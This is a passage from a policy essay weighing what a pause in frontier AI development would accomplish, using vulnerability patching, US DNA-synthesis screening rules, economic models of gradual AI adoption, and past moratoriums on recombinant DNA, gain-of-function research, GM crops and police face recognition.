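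Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks repairs have almost stopped. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, only 15 more than in early September. But the dashboard showed 629 patches in November, up from the 421 that VulnCheck noted in September. The ledger's "fixed" count may be out of date, since Garrity says Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches.

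His evidence is stronger on duplicates, which rose from two to 1,670 in those two months. The longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. He also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws he could attribute to Anthropic. That could be because most of them were never very useful to attackers or because defenders fixed them in time, but the count isn't enough to tell which.

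### Getting repairs installed

A patch protects a system only after its owner installs it. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure installation. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, which Infosecurity Magazine cited in October.

System owners now have far more security updates to install. Oracle has moved its main security updates from every three months to every month, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Schell's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports a record 1,407 Microsoft fixes in October and warns about owners who leave obsolete software running.

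System owners also have a good reason not to install every update immediately. A Microsoft security update in April could send some servers into a loop of restarts, and the company had to issue emergency repairs. It is sensible for a hospital to test an update before installing it, but the hospital stays exposed while it does. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing the details of the flaw. That helps owners who update within six weeks, but those who take three months are still exposed when the details come out.

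The length of defenders' head start depends on how soon other companies have comparable models. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to have one within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI was faster and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, five months after Glasswing started, although the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. It is still unclear when a comparable model with no working safeguards, the worst case, will be available.

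Five months was plenty of time to find flaws and enough for a well-staffed company to repair its own code, but not enough for volunteers to deal with thousands of reports or for every owner of an affected system to install the fixes.

### Screening DNA orders

People have known about the weakness in the synthetic DNA supply for much longer. Biologists order custom DNA from specialist companies, and someone could order a dangerous sequence. To screen orders, a supplier compares each one with known pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and decides whether to fill it. AI makes screening more urgent because it could help people design dangerous sequences, though they would still need somebody or something to make the DNA.

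According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private companies began working on safeguards after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. Many suppliers have screened voluntarily since then. Jason Gammack, who runs one of them, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that this arrangement is weak because screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer.

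The US government was slow to go further. On 29 April 2024 the White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which made screening a condition of federal research money. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In a letter the following summer, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted that more than 400 days had passed without a clear sign of a new one. By then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, had signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

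The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
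- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. Their whole institution can suffer for it too.

Officials will phase this in over 340 days, so it won't be fully in force until October 2027, almost three and a half years after the first framework and about 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

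Even then, privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals will be free to buy from suppliers that don't screen. The policy also leaves out benchtop machines already in use. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall is concerned about these machines, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back or exchange. Foreign suppliers are another gap, since about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, hopes that access to the American market will give suppliers elsewhere a reason to screen. That might work for suppliers with many American customers, but it gives the others little reason to screen.

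In October 2025, researchers reported that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software in computer tests. The companies responsible for the software had shipped fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The main obstacle was getting a government to require the software, which took years, and private buyers still aren't covered by a requirement.

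### What extra time would add

At the recent pace, open-source maintainers would complete roughly 1,200 more patches in another year, about a quarter of the backlog. A pause wouldn't stop new reports, because existing models can keep finding flaws. It would delay better models, which might find even more flaws but might also write better patches. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for patching. Paying more reviewers and maintainers would probably help more than a pause, since most of this work is limited by how much effort goes into it. Extra time is more useful for the last step, when millions of owners have to test updates or replace old systems.

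DNA screening would benefit more from a pause because the work has begun and has target dates. NTI wants Congress to pass a law early in the session that starts in January, covering every supplier, with binding rules within a year of enactment. If Congress did so by spring 2027, the rules could be ready by spring 2028. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. A two-year pause starting now would last beyond the date the rules could be ready and through most of the time left to reach the 80% target.

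But Washington's delay between May 2025 and November 2026 had little to do with the speed of AI development. According to ChinaTalk, biosecurity largely dropped off the administration's agenda after it promised a new framework, and the Hugging Face attack was one of the events that made officials take frontier AI risks more seriously again. A pause with fewer such scares could lead officials to neglect biosecurity again.

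NIST could also delay both kinds of repair. It catalogues software flaws for the whole country, and this spring it stopped trying to analyse all of them in detail because it couldn't keep up. It now also has to write the DNA screening standards, verify the software and test suppliers, and the policy makes those duties subject to available funding. If Congress doesn't provide the money, the October 2027 date could slip with or without a pause.

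## Letting work, schools and law adjust to existing AI

When a chatbot can do homework in seconds, teachers have to work out what the homework was for and find another way to achieve it. They can't fix the problem the way a software maintainer patches a reported flaw. Much of adjusting to existing AI is similar. Workers who lose their jobs have to retrain, and employers have to redesign the jobs that remain. Schools need new lessons and exams, legislators and courts have to settle who pays when an AI system causes harm, and governments need safety nets for people whose income falls.

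### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI while taking as given which capabilities developers create and how those capabilities spread. It describes harm as a chain of five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Rules for developers act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three. Avoidance makes risky use harder or more costly, defence makes that use less likely to do harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

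Their own examples are election manipulation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and handing important decisions to AI. The table applies their three kinds of response to work, schools and law.

| Problem | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers replace staff with AI | Tax automation or subsidise training | Redesign jobs so that staff work with AI | Income support and retraining |
| Students let a chatbot do their work | Hold supervised examinations | Use tools that give hints instead of answers | Extra teaching for those who fall behind |
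| An AI system gives dangerous advice | Make careless companies liable | Have a qualified person check the advice | Compensate the victims |

To adapt, a society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. This can be slow even when people understand the harm. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking. They worry that AI could create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage may be hard to undo. Mass job losses, for example, could cause political instability that would be harder to deal with than the job losses themselves.

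### How long similar changes have taken

In February 2013 the British government announced new versions of GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. Schools began teaching the first of them in September 2015, and pupils sat them in the summer of 2017. The change took more than four years, even though ministers knew roughly what they wanted. The two-year course took up about 40% of that time, and more money could not have shortened it.

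Liability law has adjusted about as slowly. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two laws on harm from AI and other software. One extends the EU's product liability rules to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. The other would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them, but the Commission abandoned it in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Courts will need years of cases to decide when an AI system counts as defective.

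Retraining also takes years to show results. *What Works?* (2018), by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, reviews more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the first year after they ended, but a clearer benefit after two or three years, especially if they taught new skills. A government that launched a retraining scheme at the start of a two-year pause wouldn't know by the end whether the scheme had worked.

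### How far AI has spread

Estimates of AI adoption depend a good deal on the question asked. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it started asking about AI in any part of the business, the share rose to about 17%. McKinsey surveyed nearly 2,000 people for *The State of AI* in 2025 and found that 23% worked for organisations that were expanding their use of AI agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% for organisations experimenting with them.

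These shares have probably grown since, but heavy use still seems to be concentrated in a few companies. The top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI developers' revenue from companies, according to an index from the payments company Ramp cited in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* in September 2026. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, writes in Mint that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, and that his own bank still doesn't have a chatbot that can reliably sort out a problem with a transfer.

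Studies of employment disagree, mostly about young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 1%. But their data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists reported no general rise in unemployment among exposed American workers, but found tentative evidence that young people were finding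 jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022.

These findings could all be right, because people starting their careers are a small part of the workforce and hardly affect the average. Employers can also stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom, though Brynjolfsson and his co-authors still found a fall when they compared workers within the same firm. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, retraining for people who lose their jobs will miss many of those affected, because they were never hired. They would need apprenticeships or subsidised first jobs.

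### Slower adoption to protect workers

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) examines whether society would gain if firms adopted a new technology more gradually. In its model, a machine can do some workers' jobs more cheaply. Everyone benefits from the machine in the long run, but the affected workers need time to find other work, and meanwhile their wages fall. A temporary tax on the machine makes firms use less of it, which keeps those wages up. As workers leave the affected jobs, the tax helps fewer people, so the government phases it out.

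The tax is worthwhile if workers are slow to move into other work, if their living standards fall sharply in the meantime, and if the government can't compensate them directly. Direct payments would in principle be better than a tax, but governments struggle to tell who has lost out because of a technology. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that American aid for workers displaced by trade rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings they lost.

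The paper applies the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States, where it estimates that only 2.7% of affected workers moved to unaffected jobs each year. The best policy would have been to tax automation technology at 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995 and then gradually remove the tax. The paper estimates that automation left the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lifetimes, and that the tax would have prevented this loss.

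If 2.7% of affected workers changed jobs each year, about 5% would do so during a two-year pause, and it would take about 26 years for half of them to change. Unless governments got much better at helping people change jobs, nearly all of these workers would still be in the same jobs after a pause of a few years.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) focuses on the limit on how many people a country can retrain at once. If firms adopt AI quickly, they displace workers faster than the country can retrain them. Some of these workers face long waits and low wages, and permanently give up looking for work. Firms don't take this harm into account when deciding how fast to automate, so they automate faster than would be best for society.

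In his model, the peak rate of job losses is proportional to the speed of adoption. If AI eventually displaces 20% of workers, and takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% of that total, about 2.2% of all workers would lose their jobs each year at the peak. If the same change took five years, the peak would be 4.4%. A country that could retrain 2.5% of its workforce a year would keep up with the slower change but fall far behind during the faster one.

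Levy Yeyati wants governments to expand retraining first and then let adoption accelerate, rather than simply slow AI down, because more retraining capacity raises the best speed of adoption. His model assumes the eventual number of displaced workers is fixed, so it can't show whether slower adoption could save some jobs for good. It also suggests that, to spot failure, officials should watch the share of adults who are working or looking for work as well as the unemployment rate, because people who have given up looking don't count as unemployed.

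*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) offers another reason to tax automation: laid-off workers are also customers. It models firms that each gain by replacing staff but together reduce the income people spend on their products. If ten equal firms share a market, each bears only a tenth of the demand lost through its own lay-offs, and a tax can charge it for the other nine-tenths. The paper favours spending the revenue on displaced workers, with direct payments at first and retraining for the longer term, because generous payments alone might discourage retraining.

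### Slower adoption to learn about harm

Going slowly could also help people discover which uses of AI are dangerous before they depend on them. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy that can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the industries that switched will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to remove even after finding that the chatbots harm learning.

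Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely to come. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and add others as confidence grows. The case for delay is strongest when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities. Private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

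In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average, and that half of the industries using the technology couldn't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because faster growth makes the possible disaster worse, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large long-term benefits.

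These numbers are illustrative, but they show that we might learn little from a short wait. On the same assumptions, two years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to only about 18%, and ten years to about 13%.

The model also assumes that people learn about harm as time passes, however much they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans thinks this is often wrong. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reports his argument that it is hard to judge how far AI will disrupt education or replace workers without using it in the real world.

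*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models AI adoption on the assumption that people are more likely to discover any harm the more widely they adopt AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 but may also do harm of 2, and the future counts for nine-tenths as much as the present. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 50%. If people can learn by using AI and then stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 66%, because they find out after one period whether to continue.

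This depends on being able to stop adoption. If adoption is permanent and the chance of harm is 50%, the best choice in the same example is to adopt AI at half scale and see what happens. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends running more small experiments instead of pausing development.

In an experiment in Turkish high schools, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. The researchers had to test the chatbot with real students to discover the problem, but a limited trial was enough.

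*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time, since some side effects appear only after years. It models a regulator facing a firm that knows more than the regulator and takes more risks than society would want. The regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator would have no reason to abandon this policy later. Extra time helps further if governments use it to pass laws that reduce the harm. The paper doesn't estimate how strict the cap should be, but its "scaling up" can mean development as well as use, which makes it more relevant to a frontier slowdown than the other models.

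### If only the frontier slows

The other models mostly concern slower use of a technology, whereas most proposed pauses would slow the development of new AI models and let firms use existing ones without limit. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS in September that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". She expects them to keep adopting AI whether or not new models appear. She has a commercial interest in continued adoption, but her argument fits the evidence that most firms are far from fully adopting AI.

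If she is right, a frontier pause would do little for workers whom existing AI can replace. Lehr and Restrepo compare a tax on using technology with slower technological progress. In their studies of routine jobs and Chinese imports, they find no overall gain from slower progress, even without a tax. Both policies keep up the wages of affected workers, but a small tax wastes little output and raises money the government can share out, while slower progress gives up better technology and raises no money.

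This is a serious objection to using a pause to protect jobs, though it may be weaker for AI than for the automation of routine jobs, which took decades. In the same model, slower progress is more likely to help when technology improves suddenly, workers are slow to move to other work and those affected lose a lot of income. AI could meet all three conditions if frontier models keep improving at their recent pace.

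The best reply to Mikhailov is that a frontier slowdown means people have to adjust to AI capabilities that change more slowly, even if adoption continues. Someone choosing a two-year course has to guess which jobs will still exist when it ends. Suppose AI has a 15% chance each year of making the chosen occupation obsolete while frontier models are improving, and 5% during a pause. The chance that the occupation becomes obsolete before the course ends falls from about 28% to about 10%. More people might then think retraining was worth the effort.

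Tax rates can also become outdated as AI improves. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) calculates how heavily workers who benefit from AI would have to be taxed to protect the wages of those it can replace. The necessary rate rises and then falls as AI becomes more productive. If legislators set a rate for this year's models, it could be wrong by the time the tax takes effect. Slower AI development would keep the rate roughly right for longer, but not indefinitely, because firms would still find new uses for existing models.

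A pause on building data centres, which some Democrats in Congress want, would affect adoption more directly. Rajan argues in Mint that it would make AI more expensive, so employers would be less keen to replace people with it. Companies would have more time to redesign jobs and train staff, which takes longer than laying people off but preserves more jobs. The higher price would work like Lehr and Restrepo's tax, except that much of the extra money would go to the owners of existing data centres instead of the government. Rajan also mentions taxing companies' use of AI and giving them credits for training employees, which would avoid this problem and wouldn't require a pause.

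### Do people adapt only to AI they use?

AI companies have long defended releasing models in steps by arguing that people can't prepare for something they have never used. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI said that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and adapt the economy. Bostrom worries about a jump in capability after a pause for the same reason.

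Schools' reaction to ChatGPT supports the claim. Language models had been writing passable essays for some time before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but few schools had prepared. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May, after teachers had time to see what it could do.

It isn't clear that companies release models gradually enough for work, schools and law to adjust well. In 2019 OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months, publishing larger versions as it learned how people used the smaller ones. Competition now makes it harder for a company to wait that long. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, and others support a slowdown for much the same reason. Developers could do both by releasing their existing models in small steps while delaying the next ones.

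Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, because people and organisations can change only so fast. They compare it with electricity, which barely raised factory productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. They also stress that developers learn how to make AI reliable by using it in the real world, as self-driving car companies did when they expanded their services gradually.

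"AI as Normal Technology" opposes policies that restrict access to AI and argues for making society more resilient instead. But if most organisations are decades from making full use of today's AI, a two-year pause in frontier development would set them back little, and they would still have plenty to learn from existing systems. The pause would also cover only a small part of the time they need, so work on improving retraining, examinations and liability rules would have to continue long after it ended.

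## What earlier moratoriums did with their time

Scientists, governments and companies have declared moratoriums before to gain time for other work, and the records show how much of it got done. Molecular biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, two years before Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed such research. From 2014 to 2017, and again from May 2025, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which makes germs more dangerous in order to study them. European governments blocked new genetically modified (GM) crops from about 1998 to 2004. In 2020 Amazon stopped police from using its face-recognition software.

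| Moratorium | What stopped | Purpose of the time | Who had to do the work | What they delivered | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from July 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Judging the hazards and agreeing on precautions | A scientific conference, then a committee at the National Institutes of Health | Interim rules after 7 months, full guidelines after 23 | Most experiments resumed in 1975 under rules that officials later relaxed |
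| Gain-of-function, from October 2014 | New federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | Weighing risks and benefits, then writing a policy | Two advisory bodies, then government departments | A review framework after 38 months; the target was under 12 | Funding resumed in December 2017 |
| Gain-of-function, from May 2025 | Federal funding for "dangerous" work on any germ | Replacing the existing policy | The White House science office | A new policy after 441 days; the target was 120 | It became a funding ban |
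| GM crops, from about 1998 | New EU approvals | Rules on labelling and tracing | The European Commission, Parliament and national governments | Rules in September 2003, over four years after governments demanded them | Import approvals resumed in 2004, but approvals for growing hardly did |
| Face recognition, from June 2020 | Police use of Amazon's software | A federal law | Congress | No law | Amazon extended it indefinitely |

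### Recombinant DNA

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so the committee feared that an altered strain might spread. It acknowledged that it was judging potential risks with few experimental data.

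"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", the 1974 letter that called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments, also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to set up a committee to test the hazards, develop ways to contain them and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the next year. NIH created its committee that October, and about 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975.

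*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records scientists' agreement to resume most of the work after a seven-month halt, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats to working behind airlocks. The scientists continued to defer a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs.

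NIH needed another 16 months to turn the agreement into detailed guidelines. Its committee debated three versions, and most people who wrote in about an early draft thought it was too lax. The final text, which NIH (1976) released on 23 June, was stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines at first bound only NIH-supported research, but this made up most of the field, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding.

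The scientists finished the rules well before they understood the hazards. At Asilomar they expected weakened bacteria, unable to survive outside a laboratory, to be available in the near future, and participants at a workshop on the subject ten months later still expected the same. Results from NIH's best-known test of whether bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA could harm animals weren't published until 1979. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) still described the risks as hypothetical. Most of the reassurance came from doing the research under the rules, which NIH loosened as experience accumulated.

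The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists universally observed the moratorium. That seems to be true of open research, but nobody could check the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which was taking up genetic engineering around then. The history also says that no proposed legal controls became law. That is true of Congress, but Cambridge did adopt rules. The agreement at Asilomar did not settle the public argument either. Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" followed.

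Still, the halt produced a working system of oversight in under two years. The people who had stopped their experiments badly wanted to resume them, and they could do that by agreeing on rules. Berg had already put off one of his own experiments, and two of the letter's other signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique. The organisers also narrowed the task by leaving biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the Asilomar agenda.

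### Gain-of-function research, twice

The 2014 pause followed an earlier one. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and that the outcry led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. Flu researchers had originally announced a 60-day halt.

After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the U.S. government paused new funding on 17 October 2014 for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The plan set aside six months for a federal advisory board on biosecurity to draft recommendations and for the National Academies to hold a conference to review them. Officials would then take three months to write and publish a policy, and adopting it would end the pause.

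The board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months. It had waited for a contractor's assessment of the risks and benefits, which ran to about 1,000 pages. Turning the recommendations into a policy took another 19 months. The White House issued guidance on 9 January 2017, eleven days before a new president took office, but the health department didn't adopt its framework until that December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on the day the department adopted the framework.

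The framework required a department-level review before the government funded the riskiest projects. The NIH director, Francis Collins, didn't consider this a particularly significant change, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a critic of the research, called it "a small step forward" but thought a proper review should reject such experiments. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts still wanted to know how scientists should publish dangerous findings responsibly. Three years was a long time to spend on a policy Collins described so modestly, though a formal review was better than none.

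Exemptions probably made a policy less urgent. Collins said the government paused 21 projects but later funded ten of them case by case. The researchers with the most important or best-defended projects therefore had less reason to press for a policy.

The government replaced the framework with a broader policy in 2024, and universities prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until they finished. That summer NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

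The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) assigned the job to the director of its science office and the national security adviser, working with the funding agencies. It also promoted the order's enforcement mechanisms, but these applied to researchers, not to officials who missed the deadline of 2 September 2025.

The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires institutions to check all their life-science projects for such research (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). Researchers can still get funding for borderline projects after a review that includes an independent body. Agencies had up to 120 more days, until mid-November, to issue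 guidance. The DNA screening policy required by the same presidential order came out even later.

### GM crops in Europe

The EU's moratorium on GM crops was informal. The EU approved its last GM crops under the old rules in 1998, and in June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block any more until the EU had rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Approvals needed wide support among governments, so the five could block them with the help of a few sympathisers.

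The EU did finish the work. It passed a stricter law on releasing GM organisms in 2001, created a food safety authority in 2002, and adopted the labelling and tracing rules in September 2003. The United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers were losing sales, had complained to the World Trade Organization in May 2003. The Commission had proposed the rules nearly two years before that, so the complaint may have hurried the last votes, but it didn't start the work.

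In May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import, the first approval in more than five years. It had to act alone because ministers still couldn't agree. Some governments kept opposing GM crops after getting the rules they had asked for, mainly because many of their voters didn't want the crops at all. The EU has since approved many GM products for import as food and feed. But the only new crop it approved for growing was a starch potato in 2010, and a court annulled that approval in 2013. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban growing approved GM crops on their own territory, and more than half have done so.

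### Amazon and the police

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition software, Rekognition. The company hoped this would give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules. Members introduced bills, including one to stop federal agencies from using face recognition, but Congress passed none of them. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

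More than six years after Amazon's announcement, Congress doesn't seem to have passed a general law on police use of the technology. Vermont banned most police use in 2020 and Maine restricted it in 2021, but neither state needed Amazon's moratorium to act.

The halt cost Amazon very little. A sheriff's office in Oregon, one of the few publicly known police customers, had been paying roughly $6 to $12 a month. Police forces could also buy face recognition from other companies, such as Clearview AI, so they had no urgent reason to lobby for a law that would bring Amazon back. The halt's limits were also unclear. In January 2024 it emerged that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition, and Amazon said this didn't break its commitment.

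### Why some of the work got done

Naming a body to write the rules helped when that body could issue them itself. NIH could issue guidelines for the research it paid for without waiting for a new law. Amazon was relying on Congress, where no committee had a duty to produce a bill. EU legislators did pass rules, but governments were withholding something until the rules existed, and it still took more than four years.

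Deadlines made less difference. The scientists met theirs for the Asilomar conference, but that is easier than meeting one for a policy, because a conference can open on time without any agreement. Officials took more than three times as long as planned to produce each of the two gain-of-function policies. Two cases from one field don't establish a general rule, but if an AI regulator overran by as much, a policy planned for the first year of a pause would arrive in the fourth. The EU had no deadline for its GM rules, and Amazon's one-year limit put no pressure on Congress because Congress faced no consequences when it expired.

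The best explanation for why some moratoriums finished their work and others didn't is whether somebody influential needed it done to get something they wanted. The molecular biologists did, and Iran was in a similar position during its nuclear freeze. Nobody with much influence needed a face-recognition law to restart Amazon's sales. The 2025 pause fits less well, since the affected researchers had little sway over the White House. That policy was late, but officials finished it because the administration itself wanted lasting restrictions.

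A group that wants a moratorium lifted can also set too low a standard for lifting it. Biologists largely wrote their own rules in the 1970s, and that turned out well partly because the danger was smaller than they had feared. AI companies that wanted a pause to end would have a strong reason to help a regulator finish its tests, but also to press for tests that their models could pass.

### Soon lifted or never lifted

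Matthew Barnett, who argued in 2023 against an indefinite AI pause, divides technology moratoriums into those that governments or scientists quickly lift and those that become lasting bans. He puts the 1974 DNA moratorium and the 2014 gain-of-function pause in the first group. His second group includes moratoriums on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit. It also includes the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, although that halt collapsed before governments signed a narrower treaty.

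Barnett thought that a temporary AI pause might well end up in the second group. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so a pause that required proof could last for decades. A growing overhang would also make governments more nervous about lifting it. He cited Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium, which followed the Fukushima accident in 2011 and became part of a complete phase-out. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

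Of the five cases here, only the DNA moratorium fits Barnett's division neatly. The 2014 pause lasted more than three times as long as planned, so it only loosely counts as ending "quickly", and the government has since banned funding for much the same kind of research. A moratorium can therefore move from the first group to the second years after it ends, if opposition to the technology survives. The EU lifted its halt on GM crops in law but largely kept it in practice for growing them. That is closer to another possibility Barnett raises, in which rules become so strict that they work like a ban. Amazon's moratorium has never become law, and the company has never announced that it has ended.

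His argument about proof is stronger than the division. Berg's group asked for a halt until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them, and the 2014 pause was to end when officials adopted a policy. People could meet those conditions while still uncertain about the danger. The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence are much closer to the kind that worries Barnett. The GM case also shows that even an achievable condition may not end a halt if it isn't the real reason for the opposition.

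### How far the comparison with AI goes

Five cases are very few, and two of them concern the same research in the same country. They are also cases that people remember, and a moratorium that rivals ignored from the start, or one that achieved its purpose without dispute, would be less likely to leave a long record. The pattern about interested parties is therefore a reasonable but untested guess.

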